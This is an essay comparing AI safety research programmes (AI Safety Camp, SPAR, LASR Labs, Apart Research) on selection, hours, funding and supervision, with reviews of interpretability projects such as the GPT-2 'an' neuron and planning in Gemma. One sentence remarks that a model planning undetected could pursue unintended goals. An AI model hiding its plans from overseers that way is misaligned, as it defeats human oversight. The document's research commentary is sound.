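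The later admissions to MATS are weaker evidence than they seem. The camp may have taught these people what they needed, or MATS may have overlooked them the first time, but some would surely have got in after another year without the camp. *MATS fellow selection* recommends recording how returning applicants did in earlier rounds, because otherwise MATS cannot separate real improvement from differences in who reapplies.

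The main objection is that mentors' time is scarce. A mentor who spends an hour explaining ablation to someone who will never use it has an hour less for a stronger participant. One critic argued that the best applicants now go to MATS or straight to AI companies, so the camp might not make good use of its mentors' time. Linsefors replied that MATS would not have asked most of the camp's leads to mentor, so the camp hardly draws on the scarce supply of mentors.

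Her reply works well for leads who would otherwise be working alone. It would not justify a low bar at LASR, whose supervisors come from places like Google DeepMind and could spend the time on their own research. SPAR has mentors of both kinds and lets each set the bar, which seems a reasonable compromise. Apart avoids most of the problem because hackathon participants each need little guidance, and it gives closer support only after it has seen some of their work.

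Participants' time also matters. Linsefors mentioned one person who regretted joining the camp because they could have learned more doing something else. She contrasted this with the many alumni who had told her how useful it was. However, disappointed participants are less likely to stay in touch with the organisers.

How high the bar should be also depends on how well selectors can tell applicants apart. *MATS fellow selection* found that mentors' ratings of fellows were similar across several cohorts, and concluded that quality depends more on who applies than on the scoring system. Those ratings cover only accepted applicants, so they cannot show how rejected ones would have done. SPAR tells applicants that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small. Because the mentors change each round, someone who narrowly missed a place has good reason to apply again. *How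 to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* includes a rejection letter that SPAR apparently sends to the top 10% of the people it turns down, but most rejected applicants have to guess how close they came.

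## Time, teams and money

SPAR participants can work from home for as little as five hours a week. LASR Labs requires three months of full-time work in London and pays its participants.

### Hours

AI Safety Camp asks for more time than it used to. In 2022, *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, by an outside observer, put the work at about a hundred hours. That could mean per person or per team, but per person is more likely because the camp's online edition that year lasted about five months. Over that period, a hundred hours would be roughly five hours a week for one participant, but barely more than one hour a week each for a team of four. For the 2024 edition, the camp expected at least five hours a week from every team member, including the weekly meeting. By 2026 the minimum had risen to ten hours a week, and the camp scheduled projects for the 14 weeks from 12 January to 19 April.

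SPAR participants can commit 5 to 20 hours a week, and the spring 2026 research period lasted 13 weeks. LASR teams have 12 weeks for research. Apart Research gives the length of its fellowship in months, so the table uses ten hours a week, as at the camp. The other assumptions are a 40-hour week at LASR, teams of four everywhere, and participants who work their advertised hours every week. The last is optimistic for volunteers with exams or jobs.

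| Programme | Hours a week | Weeks | Hours per person | Hours for a team of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | 5 or more | 13 | 65 or more | 260 or more |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 10 or more | 14 | 140 or more | 560 or more |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 5–20 | 13 | 65–260 | 260–1,040 |
| Apart fellowship | 10 (assumed) | 17–26 | 170–260 | 680–1,040 |
| LASR Labs, 2027 | 40 (assumed) | 12 | 480 | 1,920 |

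A LASR team of three has 1,440 hours, far more than a typical camp team. But a SPAR participant who works 20 hours a week puts in more than half as many hours as a LASR participant, and four times as many as a SPAR participant who works the minimum. When choosing between SPAR projects, it helps to ask how many hours the rest of the team will work.

Meetings take a bigger share of a short week. If a team meets for an hour each week and each participant also gets half an hour alone with the mentor, that is 30% of a five-hour week and less than 4% of a 40-hour one. The five-hour participant has about 45 hours left for everything else across the whole programme, including learning the software. That is little more than a LASR participant has in a single week. Someone with so little time would do well to pick a project where the mentor already has working code.

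The observer thought that a short programme of fixed length suits some subjects better than others. Conceptual work tends to involve a lot of unproductive exploration before it yields results, so a deadline pushes teams towards projects that resemble engineering. In interpretability, this favours running an existing method on a new model over working out what should count as a feature.

Teams can carry on after the official end. SPAR has an optional continuation. AI Safety Camp encourages teams that work well together to keep going, but recommends that nobody promise this at the start. This is sensible for people who have never met, although it means a lead can only plan for three months.

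### What a mentor's hours allow

SPAR mentors give a project between two and ten hours a week. An older page for mentors says SPAR generally expects them to meet the team weekly and each participant alone every week or two. With four participants, a one-hour team meeting every week and a half-hour meeting with each person every other week average two hours a week. That leaves a mentor on the minimum no time to read code or drafts. A mentor with ten hours could look at the data and catch a mistake that nobody thought to mention.

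An AI Safety Camp lead spends at least ten hours a week on the project, so a camp team may see more of its lead than a SPAR team sees of its mentor. However, the lead usually has less research experience than a SPAR mentor. The lead's time probably helps more when the code keeps breaking, but a team that is testing the wrong hypothesis needs someone who has made that mistake before.

SPAR also requires regular written reports from its teams, and each round ends with an online Demo Day, with prizes for the best posters and talks. In a 2025 round, teams had to submit a midterm and a final report and could present at a poster session, according to *Mentor*, SPAR's recruitment notice for that round. Written reports are especially useful for remote teams, which can easily spend an hour-long call discussing an experiment that nobody has run. AI Safety Camp has fewer set milestones. Its 2026 edition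 had an opening weekend, weekly team meetings and final presentations in late April.

Weekly meetings help even when nobody senior attends. Chris Leong, who led a camp project on AI advisors, wrote that the meetings kept him accountable and that several times he did work he would otherwise have put off until the next day.

The observer found that most mentors at earlier camps put in few hours, so participants made the decisions themselves, and the mentor gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. The camp's coordinator replied that the organisers had matched at most a few teams per camp with a suitable mentor. In 2022 the camp had mentors propose the problems, but half or more of the teams still ended up exploring something different from what their mentor had planned. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, and three others were somewhat to very positive.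 The camp has since put the person who proposes the project on the team, which should at least make it obvious when the others depart from the plan.

More supervision also has drawbacks. The observer noted that a good result is weaker evidence of a participant's ability if the mentor did much of the thinking, and that a mentor and a team might produce more by working on separate topics. This possible loss of output matters less for programmes that exist mainly to train people.

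### Teams of four and a team of 23

Most teams in these programmes have about four people, but AI Safety Camp's 2025 edition included a team of 23 working on differential equations. At ten hours a week each for 13 weeks, that team would have worked almost 3,000 hours, about 50% more than a LASR team of four.

Coordination would take up a lot of that time. A team of four has six pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 23 has 253. In an hour-long meeting of 23, each person could speak for about two and a half minutes, and the meeting would use 23 hours of work. A lead with ten hours a week could give each of the other 22 less than half an hour, even if they did nothing else. A team this big more or less has to split into groups, and someone then has to make sure that the groups use the same data and define their terms the same way.

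A big team copes better when people leave. If one person leaves a team of four, the team loses a quarter of its hours and perhaps the only person who understood the code. A team of 23 would lose only about 4% of its hours. A big team can also run the same test on several models at once, which is useful in interpretability because a result from a single small network is rarely convincing.

SPAR puts no strict upper limit on team size. Its older page for mentors allowed each project a total of 5 to 100 hours of work a week, which could mean one person working 5 hours or ten people working 10 hours each. An applicant can't infer a team's size or hours from the word "project".

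### Working remotely and part-time

Feedback is slow when people work part-time. A participant who works only on Saturdays might start an experiment one week, discover the next week that the labels were wrong, and get the mentor's advice a few days later. A full-time team could do all of this in two days. A team that sees its mentor once a week has about 13 chances to change course during the programme.

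Distance adds to the delay. AI Safety Camp lets participants work from their own time zone, so a team may have members in India and California who are rarely awake at the same time. A question that would take two minutes to answer in person can wait until the next day. In its 2024 edition, the camp gave every team a coordinator as well as a lead, presumably to leave the lead with less coordination to do.

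Volunteers can also leave more easily, since they lose no income by dropping out and often have a job or degree that has to come first. One SPAR participant was offered an AI safety role at Google during the programme and started just as it ended. Had the job started a month earlier, the team might have had to finish without them. Mentors get busy too, and not every mentor would manage what another participant praised theirs for, which was to keep offering one-to-one meetings while starting an important new job. If a SPAR mentor cancels a project before accepting anyone, applicants lose only the time they spent on the form, but they would lose far more if the mentor cancelled halfway through.

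Far more people can take part in remote programmes. LASR helps with visas and pays for flights, but someone with young children or a job they can't leave for three months is unlikely to go to London. Remote work also lets people find out whether they like research before they give anything up for it. SPAR typically rejects projects that need a laboratory, which affects biosecurity far more than interpretability.

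The participants interviewed for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* mostly thought they would prefer working remotely, but they had not tried both remote and in-person work, so this is weak evidence about which works better. The camp's coordinator suspected that conceptual research may go better with spontaneous conversations and a flip chart at a retreat, and considered adapting the online edition to machine-learning engineering teams. Most interpretability experiments are closer to engineering, since the code and plots are on a screen anyway.

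In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen says he considers the third and fourth editions the lowest in quality. The third was held in person at a Spanish hotel while he was burned out, and the fourth had to move online quickly when COVID-19 struck. Both had very little funding.

### Stipends and computing

LASR pays each participant £15,000 for the January 2027 round and also provides food, office space and flights. The stipend was £11,000 a year earlier, according to LASR Labs. Stipends for a team of four now total £60,000, excluding meals and staff costs.

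When AI Safety Camp has the money, it offers $1,500 to a lead and $1,000 to each team member. With the 9% administration fee, a lead and three members cost about $4,900. A member who works 140 hours gets about $7 an hour, which in a rich country is closer to an expense allowance than a wage. Only participants who say a stipend would help their work can get one. The camp pays leads first, then members in low-income countries, then everyone else. This order is reasonable because a project can usually continue without one of its members but probably not without its lead, and $1,000 buys more in a poor country.

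Ellen argued that stipends make people more committed and save young researchers from taking side jobs. Leong found that his stipend reduced his stress about money and let him concentrate on the work. But Tristan Williams, another former lead, thought there was reasonable doubt about whether stipends make sense, though not about paying the organisers. To check whether stipends help, the camp could compare dropout rates in editions with and without them, although other things change between editions too.

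SPAR has generally been unpaid. On the older page, SPAR told participants not to expect compensation in that round, and the 2025 recruitment notice still described the programme as a volunteer one. SPAR does offer projects up to $30,000, by application, for research expenses such as computing and access to commercial models, compared with the camp's $1,000.

If a powerful graphics processor costs $3 an hour to rent, $1,000 buys about 330 hours. That is enough for many experiments on small models, but would keep one processor running for only two weeks. With $30,000, a SPAR team could run four processors day and night for the whole programme and have money left over. Few projects need that much, but a team that wants to train its own sparse autoencoders on a large model might. Apart Research gets free computing from its partners, worth $400 for each hackathon team, more than $1,000 for each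 person in the Studio and more than $5,000 for each fellow.

### How AI Safety Camp has paid its way

AI Safety Camp's funding has always been erratic. In 2021 the camp received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to many small AI safety projects, and $35,000 from another funder. Some of its later grants came from money connected to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The camp then set aside $255,000 in case it had to return the money. In June 2023 it froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linda Linsefors and Ellen ran the 2024 edition as volunteers.

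The camp's organisers still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends, so they worked unpaid.

For the next edition, the 10th, the organisers published two example budgets. The cheaper one was $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organisers for four months. They would start the programme but not support teams during the projects. The normal budget was $313,000, which included three organisers for six months and $185,000 in stipends. Donors gave $65,500 through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, and the camp found more money elsewhere. The edition eventually cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers and $76,000 in stipends for leads and people in low-income countries. It had 32 projects, at an average cost of about $5,900 each.

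For the 11th edition, Ellen listed what the camp could do at each level of funding. With $15,000, the organisers could support ten projects but not run a full programme. With $40,000 they could host 25 projects, and with $70,000 they could hire a third organiser and host 35. Stipends for 40 projects would bring the total to $300,000. The appeal raised $45,115, and the edition went ahead with 27 projects. Even with an estimated $21,000 left over from earlier camps, the organisers had only about $2,400 per project. Ellen planned on $30,500 for each of two organisers, which is little more than four months' pay at the rate in the earlier budgets.

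The camp was short of money even though applications for its 10th edition had risen by 65%, to 405. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $30,000 through a smaller scheme but no main grant. Ellen reported that one piece of feedback was very warm, and that the fund was swamped with about 100 projects. The reviewer's objections to the camp's leads, described earlier, also worried potential donors. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 but didn't understand why other donors weren't more excited. He also disliked the camp's work on stopping or pausing AI, and wondered whether organisers were leaving because the camp lacked money and funders were holding back because it lacked organisers. Linsefors replied that she was leaving mainly because she was tired of organising.

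A commenter on AI Safety Camp's appeal suggested letting donors pay only for the projects they like. The organisers had offered to earmark donations for the 10th edition but were more reluctant by the 11th. They replied that they spend more than half their time on general communications and logistics, and that separate fundraising can cause internal conflict. Most of the cost is indeed shared, so a donor who wanted to support only interpretability would in practice pay for other projects' logistics too. But some of these donors may give nothing if they can't choose. Earmarked stipends seem a workable compromise, and the camp did not rule them out.

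AI Safety Camp reported that its appeal for the 12th edition had raised nothing by 24 January 2026, with 41 days left. The goal was $90,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations up to that amount until 31 March. With the full $180,000, the camp could run the edition and plan further ahead, and would look for an additional organiser. Basic operations alone would cost up to $126,000. Larkin's directory lists team applications for November 2026, so the camp evidently still expects to run the edition, but the listing doesn't show how much the camp has raised or whether anyone will get a stipend.

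Ellen said that more stable funding would let the organisers plan long-term and run better editions. This is plausible, because an organiser who doesn't know whether there will be another edition has good reason to look for another job. Unstable funding also affects participants. When money is short, help for teams that have already started their projects may be the next thing cut after stipends.

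### Apart's appeal and the end of a fund

Apart Research was short of money in late 2025 for a different reason. It had only about four full-time staff for all its qualified applicants. It estimated that about $1,000 would pay for one person in the Studio, $5,000 for one fellow and $12,500 for a hackathon with more than 300 participants. These were average costs. Apart said that adding one more person to an existing group costs much less, but this is true only while staff have time to spare, and Apart said they had already run out. It described donations for the Studio and the fellowship as support for its core team, so they pay for the people who help participants rather than for stipends. Another $90,000 would let it hire a second person to manage research projects.

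Other organisations can also pay Apart to run a hackathon or fellowship on a topic they care about. The disadvantage for newcomers is that the partner's interests influence the subject. Apart was still recruiting in spring 2026, as its fellowship with Atlas Computing shows.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. One of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable, and that some of the grants they liked most were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The fund did not close for lack of money. Other funders had started making many AI safety grants, and others were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

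About three-quarters of the fund's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that is expected to give out $15–25 million in its first round. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to trust and how much. At least two of the old fund's managers will take part, so AI Safety Camp might again face people who have doubted it before. But one sceptic can't easily block a grant, because another funder may trust an evaluator who likes the camp.

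The remaining quarter goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, so the camp's basic budget of $126,000 would fit. However, the fund is meant for early-stage work and supports existing organisations when they have new projects, and a 12th edition of the same programme may not count as new. Donors who would rather leave such choices to experts are also losing another option, because Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

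The closure also affects people who have just finished a programme. Lucius Bushnaq continued his project from the camp's sixth edition for two years, at first on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo Research. A part-time team with a promising result after three months often needs this kind of small grant, because its members can't work unpaid indefinitely. The Transformative AI Fund plans to accept applications from individuals at any time, without an introduction, so a participant from a little-known team can apply.

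## Projects that explain how a model does one task

A team with a few hundred hours can't explain a whole language model, but it can sometimes explain how a network does one thing, such as adding two numbers or choosing between "a" and "an". Teams from Apart Research and AI Safety Camp have tried this in at least six projects. In three, the network had learned only one task, so the researchers could work out the right answer to any question they gave it. The other three used ordinary language models, which are much harder to analyze.

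All six projects studied transformers. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits, and passes them through a stack of layers. In most layers, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), made of many simple units called neurons, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

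### Adding from the left

Children learn to add from the right, because a carry in one column changes the column to its left. A transformer that writes its answer in the usual order starts from the left, so it must compute carries before it has written the digits that produce them. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) examines how a very small network does this. Philip Quirke, the former IT professional mentioned earlier, and Fazl Barez credited Apart Lab with supporting the project and thanked Esben Kran for organising an interpretability hackathon.

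Their network had one layer with three attention heads. It learned five-digit addition from about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have memorized all the answers. Each experiment took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

According to Quirke and Barez, the network works out a typical answer digit from three columns. One head adds the two digits in the column itself and ignores any ten. Another looks one column to the right and distinguishes three cases: the digits there add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less than 9. The last head looks one column further and checks only whether that column carries. If *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *i* counts columns from the right, the answer digit is

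(aᵢ + bᵢ + c) mod 10

where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The carry c is 1 if aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ₋₁ is at least 10, or if it is exactly 9 and aᵢ₋₂ + bᵢ₋₂ is at least 10. Otherwise c is 0.

In 357 + 248, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The tens digits add up to 9, which would not carry alone, but the units add up to 15 and carry 1 into the tens. The tens then total 10, so the tens digit of the answer is 0 and the hundreds digit becomes 6. The units digit is 5, which gives the correct answer, 605.

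The rule fails on 445 + 555, one of the paper's own examples. The hundreds add up to 9, so the thousands digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens also add up to 9, which under the rule means no carry. But the units carry into the tens, which makes the tens carry into the hundreds, and the units are one column beyond those the rule uses.

| Sum | Answer digit | Total in own column | One column right | Two columns right | Rule gives | Correct |
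|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 + 248 | Hundreds | 5 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| | Tens | 9 | 15 | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Units | 15 | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| 445 + 555 | Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| | Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Tens | 9 | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Units | 10 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A network that followed the rule exactly would answer 0 instead of 1,000. Such sums are rare among random numbers. Two neighbouring columns both add up to 9 about once in 100 times, and about half of those pairs receive a carry, so a given digit far enough to the left could be wrong in about one sum in 200. Quirke and Barez made these sums more common in the training data, but the network still did badly on them. They report that they predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. This is good evidence for their account, because a wrong explanation can easily fit the sums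 a network gets right. However, they show the failure as noisy training curves and don't say how often the network gets such a sum wrong.

Ablation, which means removing parts of the network's computation, supports much of the rest of the explanation. Removing the network's computations before the equals sign made almost no difference, so the whole calculation happens in the last few steps. Removing the output of one of those steps mainly caused errors in one digit of the answer. When Quirke and Barez removed the head that adds the digits in each column, the loss (a measure of the network's error) on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

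The final step of the account is a conjecture that Quirke and Barez did not test. The three heads have ten, three and two possible results, which makes 60 combinations, and the MLP would have to store the right digit for each. They thought it was large enough to do this. They also didn't work out how the network gets the first two digits of the answer, which it learns faster than the middle ones. A second network, trained from a different random start, had the same strengths and the same weakness. They named subtraction as the natural next step, and *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers it.

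### A map of the maze

A maze is harder to solve one token at a time, because the right first step may depend on a wall at the far end. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks that solve mazes contain an internal map of them. They thanked AI Safety Camp for supporting the project at the start and for bringing many of them together. This is probably the search project that 46 applicants had made their first choice, since it studied search and its code is published under the account name "understanding-search".

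The networks received each maze as text rather than as a picture. The text listed the connections between squares in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the networks had to output the shortest path square by square. The researchers concentrated on two networks. The smaller one, with about 1.2 million parameters, was trained only on mazes without forks. The larger one, with about 9.6 million, had to choose between branches.

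On new six-by-six mazes with forks, the larger network produced exactly the right path 82% of the time and reached the target 99% of the time. The difference is mostly due to paths that went through a wall to reach the target, which happened in at least 15% of the mazes. The network's training mazes had never filled more than a six-by-six area, and on seven-by-seven mazes only 29% of its paths were exactly right.

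The team looked for a map by training linear probes on the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path. At that point the network has processed the whole maze but has not output any of its answer. Each probe predicted whether there was a wall on one side of one square. In the larger network, probes on an early layer reconstructed the maze with an average accuracy above 90%. The outer walls raise this average slightly because they are always there. In a six-by-six maze, 24 of the 144 probes can be right every time without any information about the maze.

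Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found what they called an adjacency head. From the current square, it attends mainly to squares one step away along an open passage, and much less to neighbours behind a wall. They found this head in the smaller network, where linear probes detected no clear map. The map they had found was in a different network, and they had not yet shown a link between such a head and a map in either one.

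It was also unclear whether the larger network used its map. The map became clearer during the periods of training when the network's solutions improved most sharply, which the authors called suggestive but incomplete evidence that it did. Some of the other networks they trained did well without any map the probes could read.

A follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), used the same maze-generating software. According to a short summary in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the follow-up used sparse autoencoders to show that the networks' internal models of the maze are causal, and that the networks can work with more active features than they had in training. The summary credits the adjacency heads to a different group, so it is not fully reliable about who found what, but it suggests that the first team was right to suspect that the map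 mattered.

### Differential equations

The camp's 2025 project on differential equations, which had the team of 23, did not get as far. A differential equation describes how fast something changes. The team mainly studied ODEFormer, an existing transformer with 86 million parameters that takes points along a curve and writes an equation that could have produced it. They guessed that the model works roughly as a person might, by estimating the slope at each point and then trying formulas until one matches the slopes.

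*Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations* reports intermediate results. The team tested the first half of the idea on S-shaped curves, the kind that describe a population growing until it reaches a limit. One attention head attended mostly to the steep part. Linear probes could detect when the curve was steepest but not how steep it was, which fits poorly with a theory about calculating slopes. The team suggested that they had trained the probes on too little data, or that ODEFormer stores the number in a form that a linear probe can't read.

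The successful probe is weak evidence too. This type of curve is always steepest at half its final height, so a network could find the steepest point from the height alone. The paper concedes that this doesn't require calculating the slope at every point. A Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that is steepest at about 37% of its final height, would have been a useful test. If the head and the probe had still picked out the steepest part, the simpler explanation would have been much less plausible.

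To test the second half of the idea, the team looked for R², a score that measures how well a formula fits, and found little sign of it in any layer. The test had little chance of finding it, because ODEFormer fits these equations so well that nearly all the scores were close to 1, which left almost no bad fits to train a probe on.

In other experiments, a probe could tell exponential from hyperbolic growth almost perfectly from the later layers. Probes read eigenvalues (numbers that determine how a linear system behaves) less well than the ordinary coefficients. This did not support the guess that ODEFormer works through eigenvalues. The team could not interpret the sparse autoencoders' latents. ODEFormer's solutions stayed stable even when the team severely changed the activations it was studying, so the important processing may have been elsewhere.

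After three months, the team had working tools and some hints. They still needed to find which components calculate a slope and from which points, and to show that changing the calculated slope changes the equation. Dividing the work mostly by method may have made this harder, because each group, such as the one for probes or the one for sparse autoencoders, first had to get its own tool running. A group whose only job was the slope hypothesis would have had more reason to try a second kind of curve.

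### The "an" neuron

Joseph Miller, a research engineer, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, got further in a weekend with a model nine times as large. They were taking part in a January 2023 hackathon that Apart advertised under the name it then used for its events, Alignment Jam (Alignment Jam, 2023). The judges ranked their entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, first, and the pair extended it in *We found an neuron in GPT-2*.

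GPT-2 writes one token at a time, so when it writes "an" it must already have some information about the word that comes next. Miller and Neo wanted to find where in the network this information appears. They needed a prompt that made GPT-2 predict "an", which was surprisingly hard to find, and they had to switch from the small version to GPT-2 Large. Their final prompt was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", it predicted "a" instead.

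Because the two prompts differ by only one word, the two researchers could use activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt. They ran the lemon prompt, replacing one component's output at a time with its output from the apple prompt, and scored each component by how much of the gap between the two prompts it closed. The whole MLP in layer 31 closed 49% of the gap. A single neuron inside it, number 892, closed 50%, so the rest of that MLP contributed nothing.

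This showed what the neuron does in only one sentence, so Miller and Neo ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations "an" was always the top prediction. They also compared the neuron's output weights with the direction that the model uses for each token, and found that the neuron raises the model's score for "an" unusually strongly.

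The judges included Neel Nanda, who wrote some of the software the pair used. He found the patching result convincing and the other evidence weaker. He also objected that one test the pair called ablation had flipped the sign of the neuron's activation. He said they should have set the activation to zero or, better, to an average value. He was surprised that the project worked, because he had not seen anyone seriously apply patching to single neurons.

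A reader later asked whether the pair had tried many simple word choices and kept the one that gave a neat result. The pair replied that it was the first thing they had investigated. Their answer makes the finding more credible but doesn't show that it generalizes. When they searched for a similar neuron for "though", they found one that also predicts "however".

Their explanation also shows where GPT-2 selects "an", but not how it predicts that an apple is coming. Patching suggested that information about the apple reaches the end of the prompt around layer 26 through attention, which the pair mostly did not study. Miller and Neo had said from the start that they did not have a full answer to their original question. Neo was later the first author of a 2024 paper, with Barez as a co-author, on how attention heads and MLPs interact.

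### Planning and improvising in Gemma

A model has to predict one word ahead to choose "an". In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts much further ahead when it writes verse. After a line that ended with "grab it", the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit" instead, and some of the words leading up to it changed.

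Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model with public weights, does the same. AI Safety Camp lists the paper among the results of its 2025 edition. The team used existing sparse autoencoders and wrote down a definition of planning before applying it. A latent counts as part of a plan if it passes two tests:

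- It points towards a token that the model has not yet written.
- Suppressing it at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the target from the output.

If a latent points towards the target but only has an effect just before the model writes it, the model is improvising.

Testing every combination of layer, latent and token would be far too slow, because 26 layers with about 16,000 latents each and a 100-token prompt make roughly 42 million combinations (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip). The team instead found the 20,000 to 30,000 that could recover at least 60% of a given prediction, kept those that pointed towards a later token, and suppressed them in groups of about 50. They then traced each surviving group back to its earliest effect.

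Given the same first line as Haiku, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No latents passed both tests. Some responded to sounds and others to the idea of compulsion. Those that pointed towards "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the word, so Gemma apparently chose its rhyme at the last moment.

The team then classed 60 short programming problems that the model could solve: 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation and 36 as neither. In one planning case, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python calls item 1. A latent that points towards "1" was already active several tokens before the model wrote the "1". When the team suppressed this latent, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, never wrote the "1" and failed the test.

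Another case looks doubtful. For a problem on tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), Gemma wrote a formula that contains "n+2". The team traced the plan for that 2 back to the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. If the prompt was worded like the others, "find" came just before the description of what to find. Gemma reads from left to right, so it could hardly have chosen the formula by then. Suppressing the latent did change the program, but perhaps only because the latent has a more general function. The two tests would be more convincing if they also required that the model had read enough of the prompt to form the plan.

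Nainani and colleagues also tested the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. If the six failures had been distributed randomly across the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real, although planning problems may simply be harder. The untuned model also made plans, sometimes for the wrong token. In the tetrahedral case it had two competing plans, and suppressing the bad one produced the right formula. The team concluded that instruction tuning refines planning and probably doesn't create it.

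The result on the poem is less secure, because it is a negative result from one couplet and depends on the autoencoders. These covered only the outputs of the MLPs, so the search could have missed a plan stored elsewhere in the model. The team also studied the tuned model with autoencoders trained on the untuned one, which earlier work supports but which may blur some features. *What's the plan?* (2026) has since proposed other measures of planning, also using rhymes as a test case, and a different measure could well give a different result for small models. For now, it seems safer to say that nobody has found this kind of plan in Gemma's couplet with this method than to say that small models don't plan their rhymes.

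### Punctuation

Another camp team that year studied where models store information while they answer simple logic questions. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only those and zeroed everything else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of 12 layers in GPT-2 Small, one of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma, so the GPT-2 result did not generalize to the other two models. The GPT-2 result may partly reflect the question mark's position at the end of the sample prompt. Models of this type normally compute their answer from the last token, so that token would probably matter most in the late layers whatever it was. The team could check this by putting another word after the question mark.

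### Choosing a question that a team can finish

It helps if researchers can compute the right answer themselves. Quirke and Barez could write as many sums as they liked, including the ones most likely to expose a fault. *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*, part of a list of open problems in the field, makes the related point that it is easy to mislead yourself, and that progress is much easier if you start with a network you already understand. But the differential-equations team also had a task with known answers and still found only hints.

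The teams differed in how much control they had over their networks. Quirke and Barez trained their own and could change its design. It could add with two, three or four attention heads, and they chose three because that made each head's job easiest to see. The differential-equations team mostly used a much larger network without changing it. Miller and Neo showed with GPT-2 Large that size matters less if the question is narrow enough. According to Neo's summary of the hackathon entry, they modelled their prompt on earlier work on circuits. Patching was also an established technique, so their only new step was to apply it to single neurons.

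Narrow questions are often unimportant. The hackathon's judges ranked the "an" neuron first for reproducibility, with a score of 4.4, but 11th for relevance to safety, with 2.8. Planning matters more because a model that plans undetected could pursue unintended goals. It was also much harder to identify, and the planning team could not clearly label more than half of its programming problems.

A team could make planning easier to study by first trying its tests on a small network that has to plan. The maze networks would be good candidates because researchers know the right path in advance and can move the target to see whether the first step changes. On six-by-six mazes with forks, the larger network got the first step right 87% of the time and a typical later step 99% of the time, presumably because the first step often depends on where the path has to end. If the tests found no planning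 in these networks, a negative result in Gemma would be only weak evidence that Gemma doesn't plan.

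## Projects that test the tools of interpretability

The teams that looked for maps of mazes and plans for rhymes relied on linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Other teams have tested whether these methods are reliable.

LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp have hosted projects of this kind, and researchers at Apart Research have worked on a related one. SPAR has hosted projects on the same methods, including Georg Lange's, but no known paper on autoencoders, probes or steering credits SPAR. Its projects may well have led to such papers, since a mentor employed by a university or laboratory may name only that employer on a paper.

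### Latents with holes in them

A latent that is active only on words that start with S may still miss some of them. A researcher who looks only at passages where the latent is active won't see those misses, and may wrongly conclude that it detects all words that start with S.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that latents that seem to detect a word's first letter miss some words for no obvious reason. They did the work at LASR Labs, with Joseph Bloom as last author. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Instead, a latent for "short" and its variants was active, and its direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. The team used the term "feature absorption" for cases where a latent for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs that have the feature, because a more specific latent has absorbed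 the general feature's direction.

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a bigger autoencoder replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. One autoencoder in the study had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting of this kind does little harm, because a researcher can find both latents and treat them as a pair. Repairing absorption would mean finding every specific latent that has taken over detecting the letter in some tokens, and there could be one for almost any common word.

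### Why a sparsity penalty causes absorption

A common way to make an autoencoder use few latents at a time is an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the latents' activations.

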